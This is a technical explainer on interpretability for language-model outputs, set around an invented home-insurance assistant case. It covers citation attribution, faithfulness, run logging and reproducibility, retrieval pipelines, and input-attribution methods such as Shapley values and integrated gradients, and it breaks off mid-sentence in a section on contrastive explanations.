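# What explanations of a model's output should reveal: inputs, retrieved data and intermediate steps

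## The four questions and the terms needed to ask them

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to explain the outputs of AI systems in terms people can understand. Most of this research concerns machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers, called parameters, that a training process has adjusted to fit large amounts of data. Nobody sets the parameters by hand, and a modern language model has billions of them, so nobody can tell from reading the program why it approved one customer and rejected another.

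Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the questions people ask about such systems by their object. How a model works, or how it came to one output, is a matter of interpretability. Who designed, tested and governs the system is a matter of transparency, and what records an auditor would need is a matter of traceability. Someone who asks about a single output of a language model is asking about interpretability, but that still leaves four things they may want to know:

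- Which parts of the input mattered?
- Which retrieved sources did the answer depend on?
- What did the model compute in between?
- When and how did it settle on the answer?

Each needs its own kind of evidence, and it is easy to ask one and receive an answer to another.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes the sequence of embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers at every position. These lists are called activations, or hidden states. In the later layers, the list at each position reflects much of the surrounding text as well as the token itself.

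The mixing between positions happens through attention, the central operation of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, write it as

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where three learned matrices have turned the activations into queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), and d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ compares each position's query with the keys of the others. Softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one, and each position then receives the weighted sum of the values. This is how the position at the end of a customer's question can take in a number of days from three sentences earlier.

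After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write the logit of a token y as h · W_y in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, where h is the final hidden state and W_y is a learned row of numbers for that token. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For example, if the only candidates were "No", "Yes" and "It", with invented logits of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, their probabilities would be about 82%, 11% and 7%. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces an end marker.

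So an answer is a series of predictions, each of which becomes part of the input to the next. Many models now write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. It consists of tokens like any others, and the answer may be more or less fixed well before the word "No" appears. Retrieval also works through the input. A separate program searches a document store and pastes the passages it finds in front of the question. The model then processes the passages and question together, and its computation does not record whether a fact in the answer came from a passage or from the parameters.

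Some models score rows of a table instead of continuing text. An insurer might use one to rank claims for inspection, with one row per claim and columns for the days the home stood empty, the amount, and the number of missed payments. The columns never change, and the output is a single number. In the simplest version, logistic regression, the model multiplies each column by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, counts logistic regression and decision trees as self-interpretable, meaning that the model is its own explanation. In logistic regression, the weights describe the model's general behaviour, and the weights together with one row's values explain one score. A model that combines hundreds of trees loses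 most of this interpretability. Even then, the question about inputs stays fairly well posed because the columns have names, and the questions about retrieved sources and about settling on an answer hardly arise.

### An invented case

Suppose a home insurer runs an assistant that answers customers from its policy documents. A customer writes: "We were away for 40 days, a pipe burst, we have always paid on time. Are we covered?" The search program retrieves four passages:

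- P1, which grants cover for burst pipes;
- P2, which withdraws cover once the home has been empty for over 30 days;
- P3, which gives contact details for claims;
- P4, a page from a customer booklet that repeats the 30-day limit.

The assistant answers "No" and cites P2.

A reader who checks P2 will find that the answer is correct, since 40 is more than 30. But the model could have produced this exact text in several ways. It may have used P2 and compared the two numbers. It may have taken the limit from the booklet and attached the label of the more official-looking passage. Or its parameters may already have encoded the pattern that home policies exclude long absences, in which case it would have answered "No" without either passage.

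The difference becomes visible when a source changes. Suppose the insurer raises the limit to 60 days in P2 but doesn't update the booklet. A model that relied on P2 now answers "Yes" to the same customer, while one that relied on the booklet still answers "No". A model that answered from memory keeps answering "No" even after someone corrects the booklet.

### Support, dependence and origin

"Why did it answer No?" can be a question about at least three things: what supports the answer, what the answer depends on, and where it originated. A source supports a claim if the claim follows from the source, whether or not the model used it. An answer depends on a source if the model would have answered differently without that source. The origin of an answer is the training data from which the model learned the fact, the habit or the wording.

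Researchers have used the word "attribution" for all of these. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, traced the confusion to two research communities that had worked mostly apart. Researchers working on citations used the word for a source that corroborates the output, while those working on training data used it for a training example that contributed to the output. The paper covers both uses with one definition. Given a piece of the output z, a pool of sources D, a scoring rule v and a threshold α, the attributions are all the pairs (z, s), with s in D, for which v(z, s) ≥ α. The meaning of the result depends on the pool and the rule. If the rule tests whether z follows from s, the result is support, and the pool can be any collection of sources. If the rule tests what the model would have produced without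 s, and the pool is the training data, the result is a causal claim about origin. With the same rule and P1 to P4 as the pool, the result is dependence on retrieved sources.

Some tasks need both kinds of source. In their example, the user of a legal document drafted by a model needs corroborating sources to confirm that the text follows local law, and contributing sources to learn which earlier documents it borrows from.

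Support is much the easiest of the three to check, so it may be used as a substitute for dependence. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes a case where this fails, in which a model recalls an answer from training and then attaches a document that happens to confirm it. The citation is correct, but following it doesn't show the reader where the answer came from.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens. In a test they call value substitution, they replaced a fact throughout the retrieved passages with a false one, asked the question again, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Across six open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from the model's memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation, about the same share as among claims that came from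 the passages.

These models are small by late-2026 standards, and the rate depends on the test's design. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 8.2% at the default setting and 4.6% when the false date was only two to five years from the true one. The main questions also drew on encyclopedia facts, which a model is more likely to have memorised than one insurer's terms. In most of the study's citations, the model had used the passage it cited, and the same is probably true of the citation to P2. But a reader cannot identify the exceptions by checking the cited passage, because an answer from memory can also match it.

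P2 and P4, the booklet passage, both state the limit, so removing either one alone would probably leave the answer at "No". Neither passage passes the test for dependence on its own, although the answer may depend entirely on the pair. It would be odd to tell the customer that no source mattered. A claim about dependence therefore has to specify what was removed and what was left in place.

Origin is harder still because access to the training data is an obstacle in practice, though in the abstract it looks like the same problem. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the scoring of input features, training examples and model components as a single task, in which one function assigns scores for a given output and only the scored items change. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds long word-for-word matches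 between an output and the complete training data of the OLMo models, which their developers have made open to inspection. A match shows where a model may have learned a phrase but does not prove that the model learned it there. Madsen and colleagues use a looser connection, identifying the training documents that the model represents most similarly to its output. They label the result "similarity not causation", since a causal claim would require estimating how the model would have turned out if trained on other data.

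Outsiders can do neither for the best-known commercial models. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) mostly limits its analysis to the OLMo and Llama families for this reason, and lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the models it could not cover. An insurer that rents such a model can investigate support and dependence, but not origin.

### Faithful and plausible, post-hoc and built-in

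Suppose the assistant adds that the claim fails because the home was empty for more than 30 days. Most people would accept that explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) set the terms the field still uses for this distinction. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. If the assistant would also have refused a customer who was away for 20 days, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

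They thought this combination might be the worst. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows what the prediction was actually based on. They also argued that human approval is not evidence of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

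An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, even though every highlight misreported what the model had relied on.

The NIST report makes a related distinction between decision accuracy and explanation accuracy. The answer "No" can be correct under the policy even if the explanation of how the model reached it is false. An explanation can also be true when the answer is wrong, and an engineer trying to repair the assistant would most want an explanation of this kind. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Because any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expected that somebody would always find inputs on which a given method fails.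 They asked for measures of how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs. Tests of faithfulness change something in the model or its input and compare the result with what the explanation implied.

A post-hoc explanation is computed after training for a model that was not built to provide one. The alternative is to use a model that is explainable by design, such as logistic regression, which is simple enough to interpret directly. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs argue that post-hoc methods rely on structure that training never created. For example, blanking out a word to test whether it mattered may give the model an input unlike any it was trained on, in which case the change in output partly reflects how the model handles unfamiliar input. Similarly, if a small classifier can learn to identify a concept from the model's activations, the information is present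 there, but the model may not use it.

They require a faithful attribution to have agreement and validity. Agreement means that its scores predict, to within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Validity means that the model's training covered that kind of intervention. Their own model, Steerling-8B, was trained on text with masked tokens, so masking a token is a valid intervention on it.

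Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against taking such designs on trust. They argued that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified, because researchers had treated attention weights as a ready-made explanation until others produced evidence against it. The Guide Labs definition partly meets this objection, since an outsider could check agreement by experiment, and Guide Labs says it does not promise that the whole model is understandable. Because the insurer's assistant runs on an ordinary commercial model, any explanation the insurer obtains will be post-hoc.

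### Published lists of what an explanation should answer

Several bodies have tried to list what people are owed when they ask for an explanation, and the lists differ more than one might expect.

In a list Guide Labs published in August 2026, Madsen and colleagues want a user to be able to ask of any output what in the input mattered, which topics or ideas inside the model were responsible, and which training data the output resembles. These questions cover inputs, intermediate computation and a weak form of origin. The list has no question about retrieved sources or about when the model settled on its answer. A retrieved passage is a run of input tokens, so one could add up the token scores for each passage, but the total would not show whether the answer would change accordingly if P2 stated a different limit. Madsen and colleagues discuss written reasoning mainly as an example of an explanation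 that training has not tied to the computation.

*What goes into an explanation?*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, starts from the person affected by a decision and names six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Four of them are mostly about the organisation's conduct, which Mittelstadt would class as transparency. The rationale type covers which features weighed most and how the model's variables and rules turned inputs into an output, so it addresses the input question and, at least for simple models, the question about computation.

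The data type is closest to the question about sources. It tells people what data went into a particular decision and where that data came from, so that they can object if some of it was wrong. That would help a customer who had really been away for 28 days. But a list of the data used would include P3, the contact details, in the same way as P2. None of the six types covers when the answer was settled, which is unsurprising because the guidance dates from 2020, before assistants that reason in writing were in general use.

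The status of this list may change. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* presents the guidance as good practice and says it is not a statutory code. However, the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) reports that regulations with effect from 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that in October the ICO still counted its guidance on explaining decisions among the documents it was building on. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, lists new guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

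NIST's four principles from 2021 are standards for explanations more than questions to ask of a model. A system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. Its intended audience should be able to understand the explanation. The explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, a property also called faithfulness. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. A system could meet all four principles and still leave any of the four questions unanswered, because the principles do not specify what the reasons must be about.

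| List | Inputs | Retrieved sources | Intermediate computation | Settling on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | Yes | Omitted | Yes, as concepts | Omitted |
| ICO | Yes | Partly: data used and its provenance | Partly: how variables and rules produce the output | Omitted |
| Phillips and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### What full answers would look like for the insurer

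A full answer about inputs would score each part of the customer's message by how much it affected the "No", and would state what change the score refers to. It might report that "40 days" had the largest effect and that "we have always paid on time" had none. (These findings, like those below, are invented.) It would also have to account for combinations, since 40 days matters only in relation to the limit of 30. And it would cover text the customer never sees, such as the insurer's standing instructions to the assistant.

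A full answer about sources would record, for each of P1 to P4, whether it supports the model's answer and whether the model's answer depends on it. Judging support takes only careful reading. P2 and P4 each support "No" when combined with the 40 days, and P3 is irrelevant. Judging dependence takes experiments on the model. These might show that the answer stays the same when either P2 or P4 is removed but changes when both are, in which case the citation of P2 would be accurate but incomplete. If the answer stayed the same even with both removed, the citation would be correct but unfaithful.

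The question about computation is how the model got from the input tokens to "No". A full answer would identify the features involved and show how they influenced one another and raised the probability of "No". Features are directions or units in the activations that respond to a recognisable concept, such as an empty home or a number above a limit. The insurer would most want to know whether the model compared 40 with 30 at all. A model that merely reacts to "away" near "burst" also answers "No" here, but gives the wrong answer to a customer who was gone for a weekend.

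If the assistant writes out its reasoning before it answers, a full account of when the answer settled would identify the commitment boundary, the step after which the final answer no longer changes. Suppose the reasoning has six steps and compares the 40 days with the limit in the fifth. A boundary at the fifth step would fit the idea that the comparison decided the answer. A boundary at the first step would mean that the model settled on "No" before it mentioned the limit, so the insurer would have little reason to give the customer those six steps as the grounds for refusal.

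## Recording the run and what was retrieved

Most explanations of an output require going back to the run that produced it, and often running the model again with something changed. Mittelstadt points out that a system has to record the data needed for this while it operates, because nobody can compute an explanation afterwards without it.

The visible conversation is a small part of what the insurer would need:

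| Record | What the insurer could not find out later without it |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including hidden instructions | Whether a standing instruction such as "refuse if in doubt" contributed to the "No" |
| Model version | Whether a rerun uses the same parameters |
| Sampling settings | How much chance played a part in the wording or the answer |
| Rewritten search query | Whether the search program looked for what the customer had asked |
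| Candidate passages with scores | Which passages narrowly missed the prompt, and at what stage |
| Passages finally supplied, word for word | What the documents said on that day |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether a wrong fact came from a database and not from the model |

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for the hidden instructions, the search query and the retrieved documents. Its example entries give each document an ID and a score. The ID would show that P2 was retrieved, but if the insurer later changes the limit in P2 from 30 days to 60, the ID will lead to text the model never processed. So the insurer has to keep a copy of the retrieved text or every old version of its documents.

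The record should also distinguish the model that the software requested from the model that responded, because some services pass requests on to another provider's model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has a separate field for each.

### Why a rerun can differ

Even if the insurer has kept everything in the table, it may get a different reply when it submits the same prompt again. The simplest reason is that the software usually draws each token at random. Before applying softmax, the software divides every logit by a setting called temperature, and a higher temperature makes the draw more random. In the earlier example with invented logits, the probability of "No" was 82% at temperature 1, but it would be 98% at temperature 0.5 and 60% at temperature 2.

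These draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) includes code that runs two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, with the same seed, prompt and settings, which should make them produce identical text. Repeating the prompt reliably reproduces the text only if the generator is reset first, because each draw uses the next number in the sequence.

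At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, but on commercial services the same prompt can still produce different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the software splits up the long sums inside the model. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is, which the insurer has no record of.

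A slight difference in logits rarely changes which token is chosen unless two tokens have similar logits. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation in token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. A short "No" with a probability of 98% would almost certainly come out the same. Written reasoning is more likely to change because it contains many more tokens, and one changed token alters the input to all the later ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites earlier work in which longer outputs varied more between runs.

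Identical reruns are possible, but they are slower. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the open model Qwen3-8B, with a slowdown of about 61.5% in the basic version. It also describes LLM-42, an approach that takes less computation and enforces identical results only for the requests that need them. An insurer that rents a model has less control. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and offers a seed setting and a system fingerprint so developers can track such changes.

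This matters for any explanation that relies on reruns. If the insurer removes P2 from the prompt and the answer changes, it has to know how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same. It should also reuse the saved passages instead of searching again. Hydari and Iqbal note that a rerun against a live database or search index is a different experiment.

### How a passage reaches the prompt

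Retrieval usually takes four steps, and a passage can drop out at any of them.

1. **Splitting.** A program cuts the documents into passages short enough to search and to fit in a prompt.
2. **Similarity search.** An embedding model turns each passage into a single list of numbers. It does the same with the query, and the program picks out the passages whose lists are most similar to the query's.
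3. **Reranking.** A slower model processes the query together with each of these candidates and gives each pair a new score.
4. **Cutting to length.** The program keeps passages from the top of the new ranking until it reaches a limit.

The usual measure in the second step is cosine similarity, which for a query q and a passage d is

s(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by the product of their lengths. For instance, a query (3, 4) has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 to a passage (4, 3), but only 15/25 = 0.6 to a passage (5, 0). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

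Now suppose the insurer's policy contains a fifth relevant passage, P5: "This limit is 60 days if someone inspects the home at least once a week." In the policy it comes straight after the 30-day limit, but the splitting program happened to cut between the two sentences. The assistant also rewrote the customer's message as the search query "burst pipe cover claim", and the program keeps only four passages. The log shows these scores, all invented:

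| Passage | Similarity (rank) | Reranker score (rank) | Supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, burst-pipe cover | 0.86 (1) | 0.93 (1) | Yes |
| P2, 30-day limit | 0.81 (2) | 0.88 (2) | Yes |
| P4, customer booklet | 0.79 (3) | 0.80 (3) | Yes |
| P3, claims contact details | 0.70 (5) | 0.55 (4) | Yes |
| P5, inspection exception | 0.72 (4) | 0.41 (5) | No |

Given the four supplied passages, "No" is correct. With P5 added, the right reply is to ask whether anyone inspected the home, since 40 days is within the longer limit. A reader who checked the answer against only the four supplied passages would find nothing wrong with it.

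"Why P3 and not P5?" is a more useful question than "why P3?", because the insurer can answer it by finding a change that would have reversed their order. The log shows that P5 was ahead of P3 after the similarity search, so the reranker moved it below the cutoff. The insurer can then rerun the reranker with the missing part of the customer's message restored, as "burst pipe cover, home empty 40 days". If P5 now scores 0.69 and P3 scores 0.38 (also invented), the rewritten query explains the omission. But a limit of five passages would also have let P5 in, as would splitting the text in a different place so that the exception stayed with its rule. All three explanations are true, but the insurer would probably do best to change the splitting, since an exception separated from its rule is hard to find with any query.

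### Retrieval is a second model

The log records which stage dropped P5, but not why the reranker gave it 0.41. The reranker and the embedding model are also learned models, with versions that need recording and parameters that nobody can interpret. If the insurer explained only the language model, its explanation would be incomplete.

Keyword search scores are easier to explain than embedding scores. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) tested how adding AI-written explanations to Arabic poems affected search results. Keyword search results improved mainly with the number of words an explanation shared with the query. Results from embedding models depended more on how much closer the explanation moved the poem to the query in the embedding space. A list of shared words therefore explains much of a keyword search result, but an embedding score can be high even when the query and the text have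 no words in common.

In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain such scores by listing the features that the query and the document share. To find these features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each embedding from a limited number of features, and have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most. Because a document's point may be implicit, they also use small networks to estimate the embeddings of its summary, its purpose and a question-and-answer version, and look for shared features there too. For a question about Marx's account of profit, a standard autoencoder gave "Detailed explanations of concepts" as a shared feature, while theirs gave "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

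That second description sounds better, but this shows only that it is plausible. The feature was inactive in the document's original embedding and appeared only in the estimated versions. Cai and colleagues therefore removed the shared features' directions from the original embeddings and computed the scores again. Similarity fell on all seven datasets, and on average it fell further than with the standard autoencoder's features. This is reasonable evidence that the features, as a set, affect the score. The method would not explain the loss of P5, because it applies to embedding scores and it was the reranker that dropped P5.

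*Factuality and Transparency Are All RAG Needs! Self-Explaining Contrastive Evidence Re-ranking* (2025) proposes a reranker meant to mark the words that contributed to a passage's rank. The paper's initial results cover only the search model, so it is still unknown whether the marked words are the ones that affected the rank.

### When a summary replaces the passages

Some systems compress the retrieved passages before the language model processes them, which saves money and time. If the compressor writes a summary, the assistant may cite the summary instead of the passages. Suppose the compressor combines P1, P2 and P4 into "Burst pipes are covered unless the home is empty for over 30 days." Even if the assistant cites that sentence accurately, the insurer may be unable to tell whether the 30-day limit came from the policy or the booklet.

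In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) measured the problem on 944 ambiguous factual questions, each with five retrieved passages. A RECOMP-type compressor summarised the passages to about 8% of their length, and a 7-billion-parameter model answered from the summaries with citations. A separate language model judged whether the cited text implied each statement. Citation precision, the share of citations the judge accepted, was 0.86 when measured against the summaries and 0.12 against the original text.

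The second figure is uncertain, partly because the summaries carried no links to their sources and Mody's program had to infer them. For each summary sentence, it took the ten original snippets with the most similar wording and kept each one that, according to the same judge, by itself implied the sentence. This method misses paraphrases and sentences that combine several snippets, and it found a source for only about 41% of the summary text. The same model chose the sources and scored the citations, so its errors could compound, and no human checked its judgements. On 100 of the questions, a different judge gave similar figures of 0.78 and 0.13.

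Precision was only 0.51 even with the full, uncompressed passages, so the fair comparison is between 0.51 and 0.12, which is still a large drop. A compressor that copied whole sentences and kept their IDs scored 0.49 against the originals at about a quarter of the length, but the answer accuracy score fell from 0.34 with the full passages to 0.26. An insurer that uses written summaries should at least log the summary, the original passages and which passages were used for each sentence.

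### Agents and the minimal explanation packet

An agent is a system in which a language model plans, calls tools, reads their results and decides what to do next. An agent version of the assistant might look up the customer's policy, check the payments and open a claim. If the policy lookup timed out and the retry returned last year's policy, the final answer alone would not show this. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging every step, including failed checks, retries and changes to the agent's memory.

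Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey led from the Vector Institute in Toronto, propose a standard record for this purpose, the minimal explanation packet. It contains:

- a short summary of the plan, with the main decisions and rejected alternatives;
- the IDs of retrieved sources and a hash of each, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits it;
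- the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool call;
- any safety rules the run triggered and any disparities between groups of people;
- cryptographic signatures and timestamps;
- estimates of energy use, carbon emissions and computing steps.

Software also checks the packet before the system releases a decision. The signatures must be valid, the hashes must match the log, the agent's actions must agree closely enough with its plan, and the disparity between groups must be below a set limit. If any check fails, the system flags the decision for a person to review and rolls it back.

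The proposal is sensible, but Raza and colleagues haven't tested it in a working system. Their sample packet has no fields for the model version or sampling settings, so it doesn't record enough to repeat the run. A hash can show that somebody edited P2, but it can't be used to recover the old wording.

They suggest checking an answer's faithfulness by the share of cited sources that appear among the retrieved ones:

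|cited ∩ retrieved| / max(1, |cited|)

The insurer's assistant cited P2 and had retrieved it, so it scores 1. The check is useful because an invented citation would score 0. But the assistant would also score 1 if it answered from memory and attached P2 afterwards, so "faithfulness" is too strong a name for this measure.

A log can rule out some sources. P5 was not in the prompt, for example, so the model cannot have taken the exception from there. But no log can show which passages in the prompt influenced the output, or whether any did. To find that out, the insurer has to change one of the recorded items and run the model again.

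## Measuring which parts of the input mattered

Input attribution gives each part of the customer's message a score, usually by changing the message and running the model again. The insurer has to decide which output to explain, which parts to score, what to replace a removed part with, and which method to use. Most research is about the method, but the other decisions can change the scores just as much.

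### Output, units and baseline

To score parts of the input, the insurer needs a number to track, but the assistant produces text. Because the reply starts with "No", the insurer can track the log-odds of that token, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 3 to about 95%. Log-odds are more useful than the probability itself, which hardly changes once it is close to 100%.

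The units can be tokens, words, phrases, sentences or the columns of a table. Smaller units look more precise, but they take more runs and often mean little on their own. Deleting "40" from "We were away for 40 days" leaves "We were away for days", which still implies that the home was empty. Retrieved passages can also be units, but finding out whether an answer depended on them takes further tests.

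Researchers call whatever replaces a missing unit the baseline. With text, the insurer can delete the unit, replace it with a neutral token, or have another model write a replacement. It can't leave out a column of a table, because the model needs a number there. Zero isn't always neutral. In a column for the number of days a home stood empty, it means the home was never empty, which suggests a lower risk. The insurer could instead use the average over past claims or a value drawn at random from them.

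Suppose the insurer divides the message into A ("We were away for 40 days"), B ("a pipe burst") and C ("we have always paid on time"). It always keeps the question "Are we covered?" and deletes whichever parts it wants absent. The eight possible messages give these invented results:

| Parts kept | Log-odds of "No" | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 27% |
| A | 1 | 73% |
| B | −1 | 27% |
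| C | −1 | 27% |
| A and B | 3 | 95% |
| A and C | 1 | 73% |
| B and C | −1 | 27% |
| A, B and C | 3 | 95% |

The full message raises the log-odds by 4, from −1 to 3. The absence alone accounts for 2 of this increase. The burst pipe has no effect alone but adds 2 when the absence is also present, which fits a policy that withdraws burst-pipe cover from empty homes. The payment record has no effect in any combination.

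### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Leave-one-out ablation deletes each part in turn from the full message:

score(i) = v(all parts) − v(all parts except i)

where v is the log-odds of "No". A scores 3 − (−1) = 4, B scores 3 − 1 = 2, and C scores 3 − 3 = 0. These add up to 6, although the total change was only 4. The joint effect of A and B, which is worth 2, disappears whichever of them the insurer deletes, so it counts towards both scores.

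Repetition causes the opposite error, as it does with P2 and P4. If the customer had mentioned the long absence twice, both statements might score 0.

Shapley values handle both situations by using every combination of parts. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together, and SHAP is the application of the idea to machine-learning models. The calculation starts with no parts, adds them one at a time in some order, and records how much each one changes the log-odds when it arrives. It does this for every order:

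| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 4, because every order starts at −1 and ends at 3, so the averages also add up to 4. Averaging splits the joint effect of A and B equally between them, so A gets 2 + 1 and B gets 0 + 1. Leave-one-out uses only the change each part makes when it is added last. Those figures come from different orders, so they don't have to add up to 4.

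In general, for d parts,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain part i. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds to S.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties. The scores add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal scores, a part that never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the proof takes v as given. It has no bearing on whether deleting a sentence was a sensible way to make it absent.

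The other drawback is the amount of computation. Exact Shapley values require calculating v for all 2ᵈ combinations, which is 8 for three parts and over a million for twenty. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible for more than about twenty parts. The usual solution is to sample some of the orders, which gives an unbiased estimate that improves with more samples. For the insurer's claims-ranking model, the TreeSHAP algorithm can compute exact values quickly by using the structure of the decision trees.

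### Local surrogate models

LIME, another popular method, approximates the model with a much simpler one that only has to work for messages similar to this one. It creates altered copies of the message, records the output for each, and finds the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ π(zᵢ) · (w · zᵢ − S(xᵢ))² + λR(w)

Here xᵢ is an altered message, S(xᵢ) is the resulting log-odds, and zᵢ is a list with a 1 for each part present and a 0 for each part absent. The function π gives more influence to altered messages that resemble the original. The term λR(w) penalizes complexity in the simple model, and the fitted weights w are the scores for the parts.

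These scores depend on which copies go into the fit. With equal influence for every copy, a constant term and no penalty, the invented values give:

| Messages in the fit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one part deleted | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At most two parts deleted | 3.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| All eight | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With single deletions, the fit gives the same scores as leave-one-out. With all eight messages, it matches the Shapley values here, though it wouldn't always. The payment record scores 0.25 in the middle row, even though deleting it never changed the output. A weighted sum can't represent an effect that exists only when A and B occur together, so the fit spreads the error over all three parts.

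KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, is a regression of the same kind. It gives a message that keeps k of the d parts a weight of

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of d. For the empty and the full message this weight is infinite, so the fit has to match those two exactly. Sarpong and Commey cite the proof that a fit to all combinations then gives exactly the Shapley values. In practice people fit it to a sample, and it becomes an estimate.

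### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Anyone with the model's parameters can compute the gradients for all input tokens in a single backward pass, which takes much less computation than repeated deletions. But Madsen and colleagues object that people usually want to know the effect of removing something, and a gradient predicts that only if the model is roughly linear all the way from the original input to the input with that part removed.

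Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the running case, we can treat a, b and c as dials that turn parts A, B and C up from 0 to 1. The formula f = −1 + 2a + 2ab matches all eight values in the table. At the full message, the gradient is 2 + 2b = 4 for A and 2a = 2 for B, the same as the leave-one-out values. If all three dials turn up together, the gradient for A rises steadily from 2 to 4 and averages 3, while the gradient for B rises steadily from 0 to 2 and averages 1. Integrated gradients therefore gives 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods agree for formulas of this type but can differ in a real network.

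In a language model, integrated gradients scores each number in a token's embedding, and the software adds these scores to get one score for the token. It approximates the integral with a series of steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Most points along the line from the baseline to the actual input are blends of embeddings that don't correspond to any real word.

### Contrastive explanations

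People who ask why a model answered "No" usually want to know why it chose "No" over some alternative, which researchers call the foil. The explanation depends on the foil. For example, "A pipe burst" might make both "No" and "Yes" more likely, and a reply that asks what happened less likely. An insurer that wanted to know why the customer got "No" rather than "Yes" could apply any of the methods above to the difference between those two logits.

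Another kind of contrastive explanation is a small edit that changes the answer, such as "if you had written 20 days, the reply would have been Yes". Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, search for these edits automatically. Given the original prompt x₀, they look for a prompt x that

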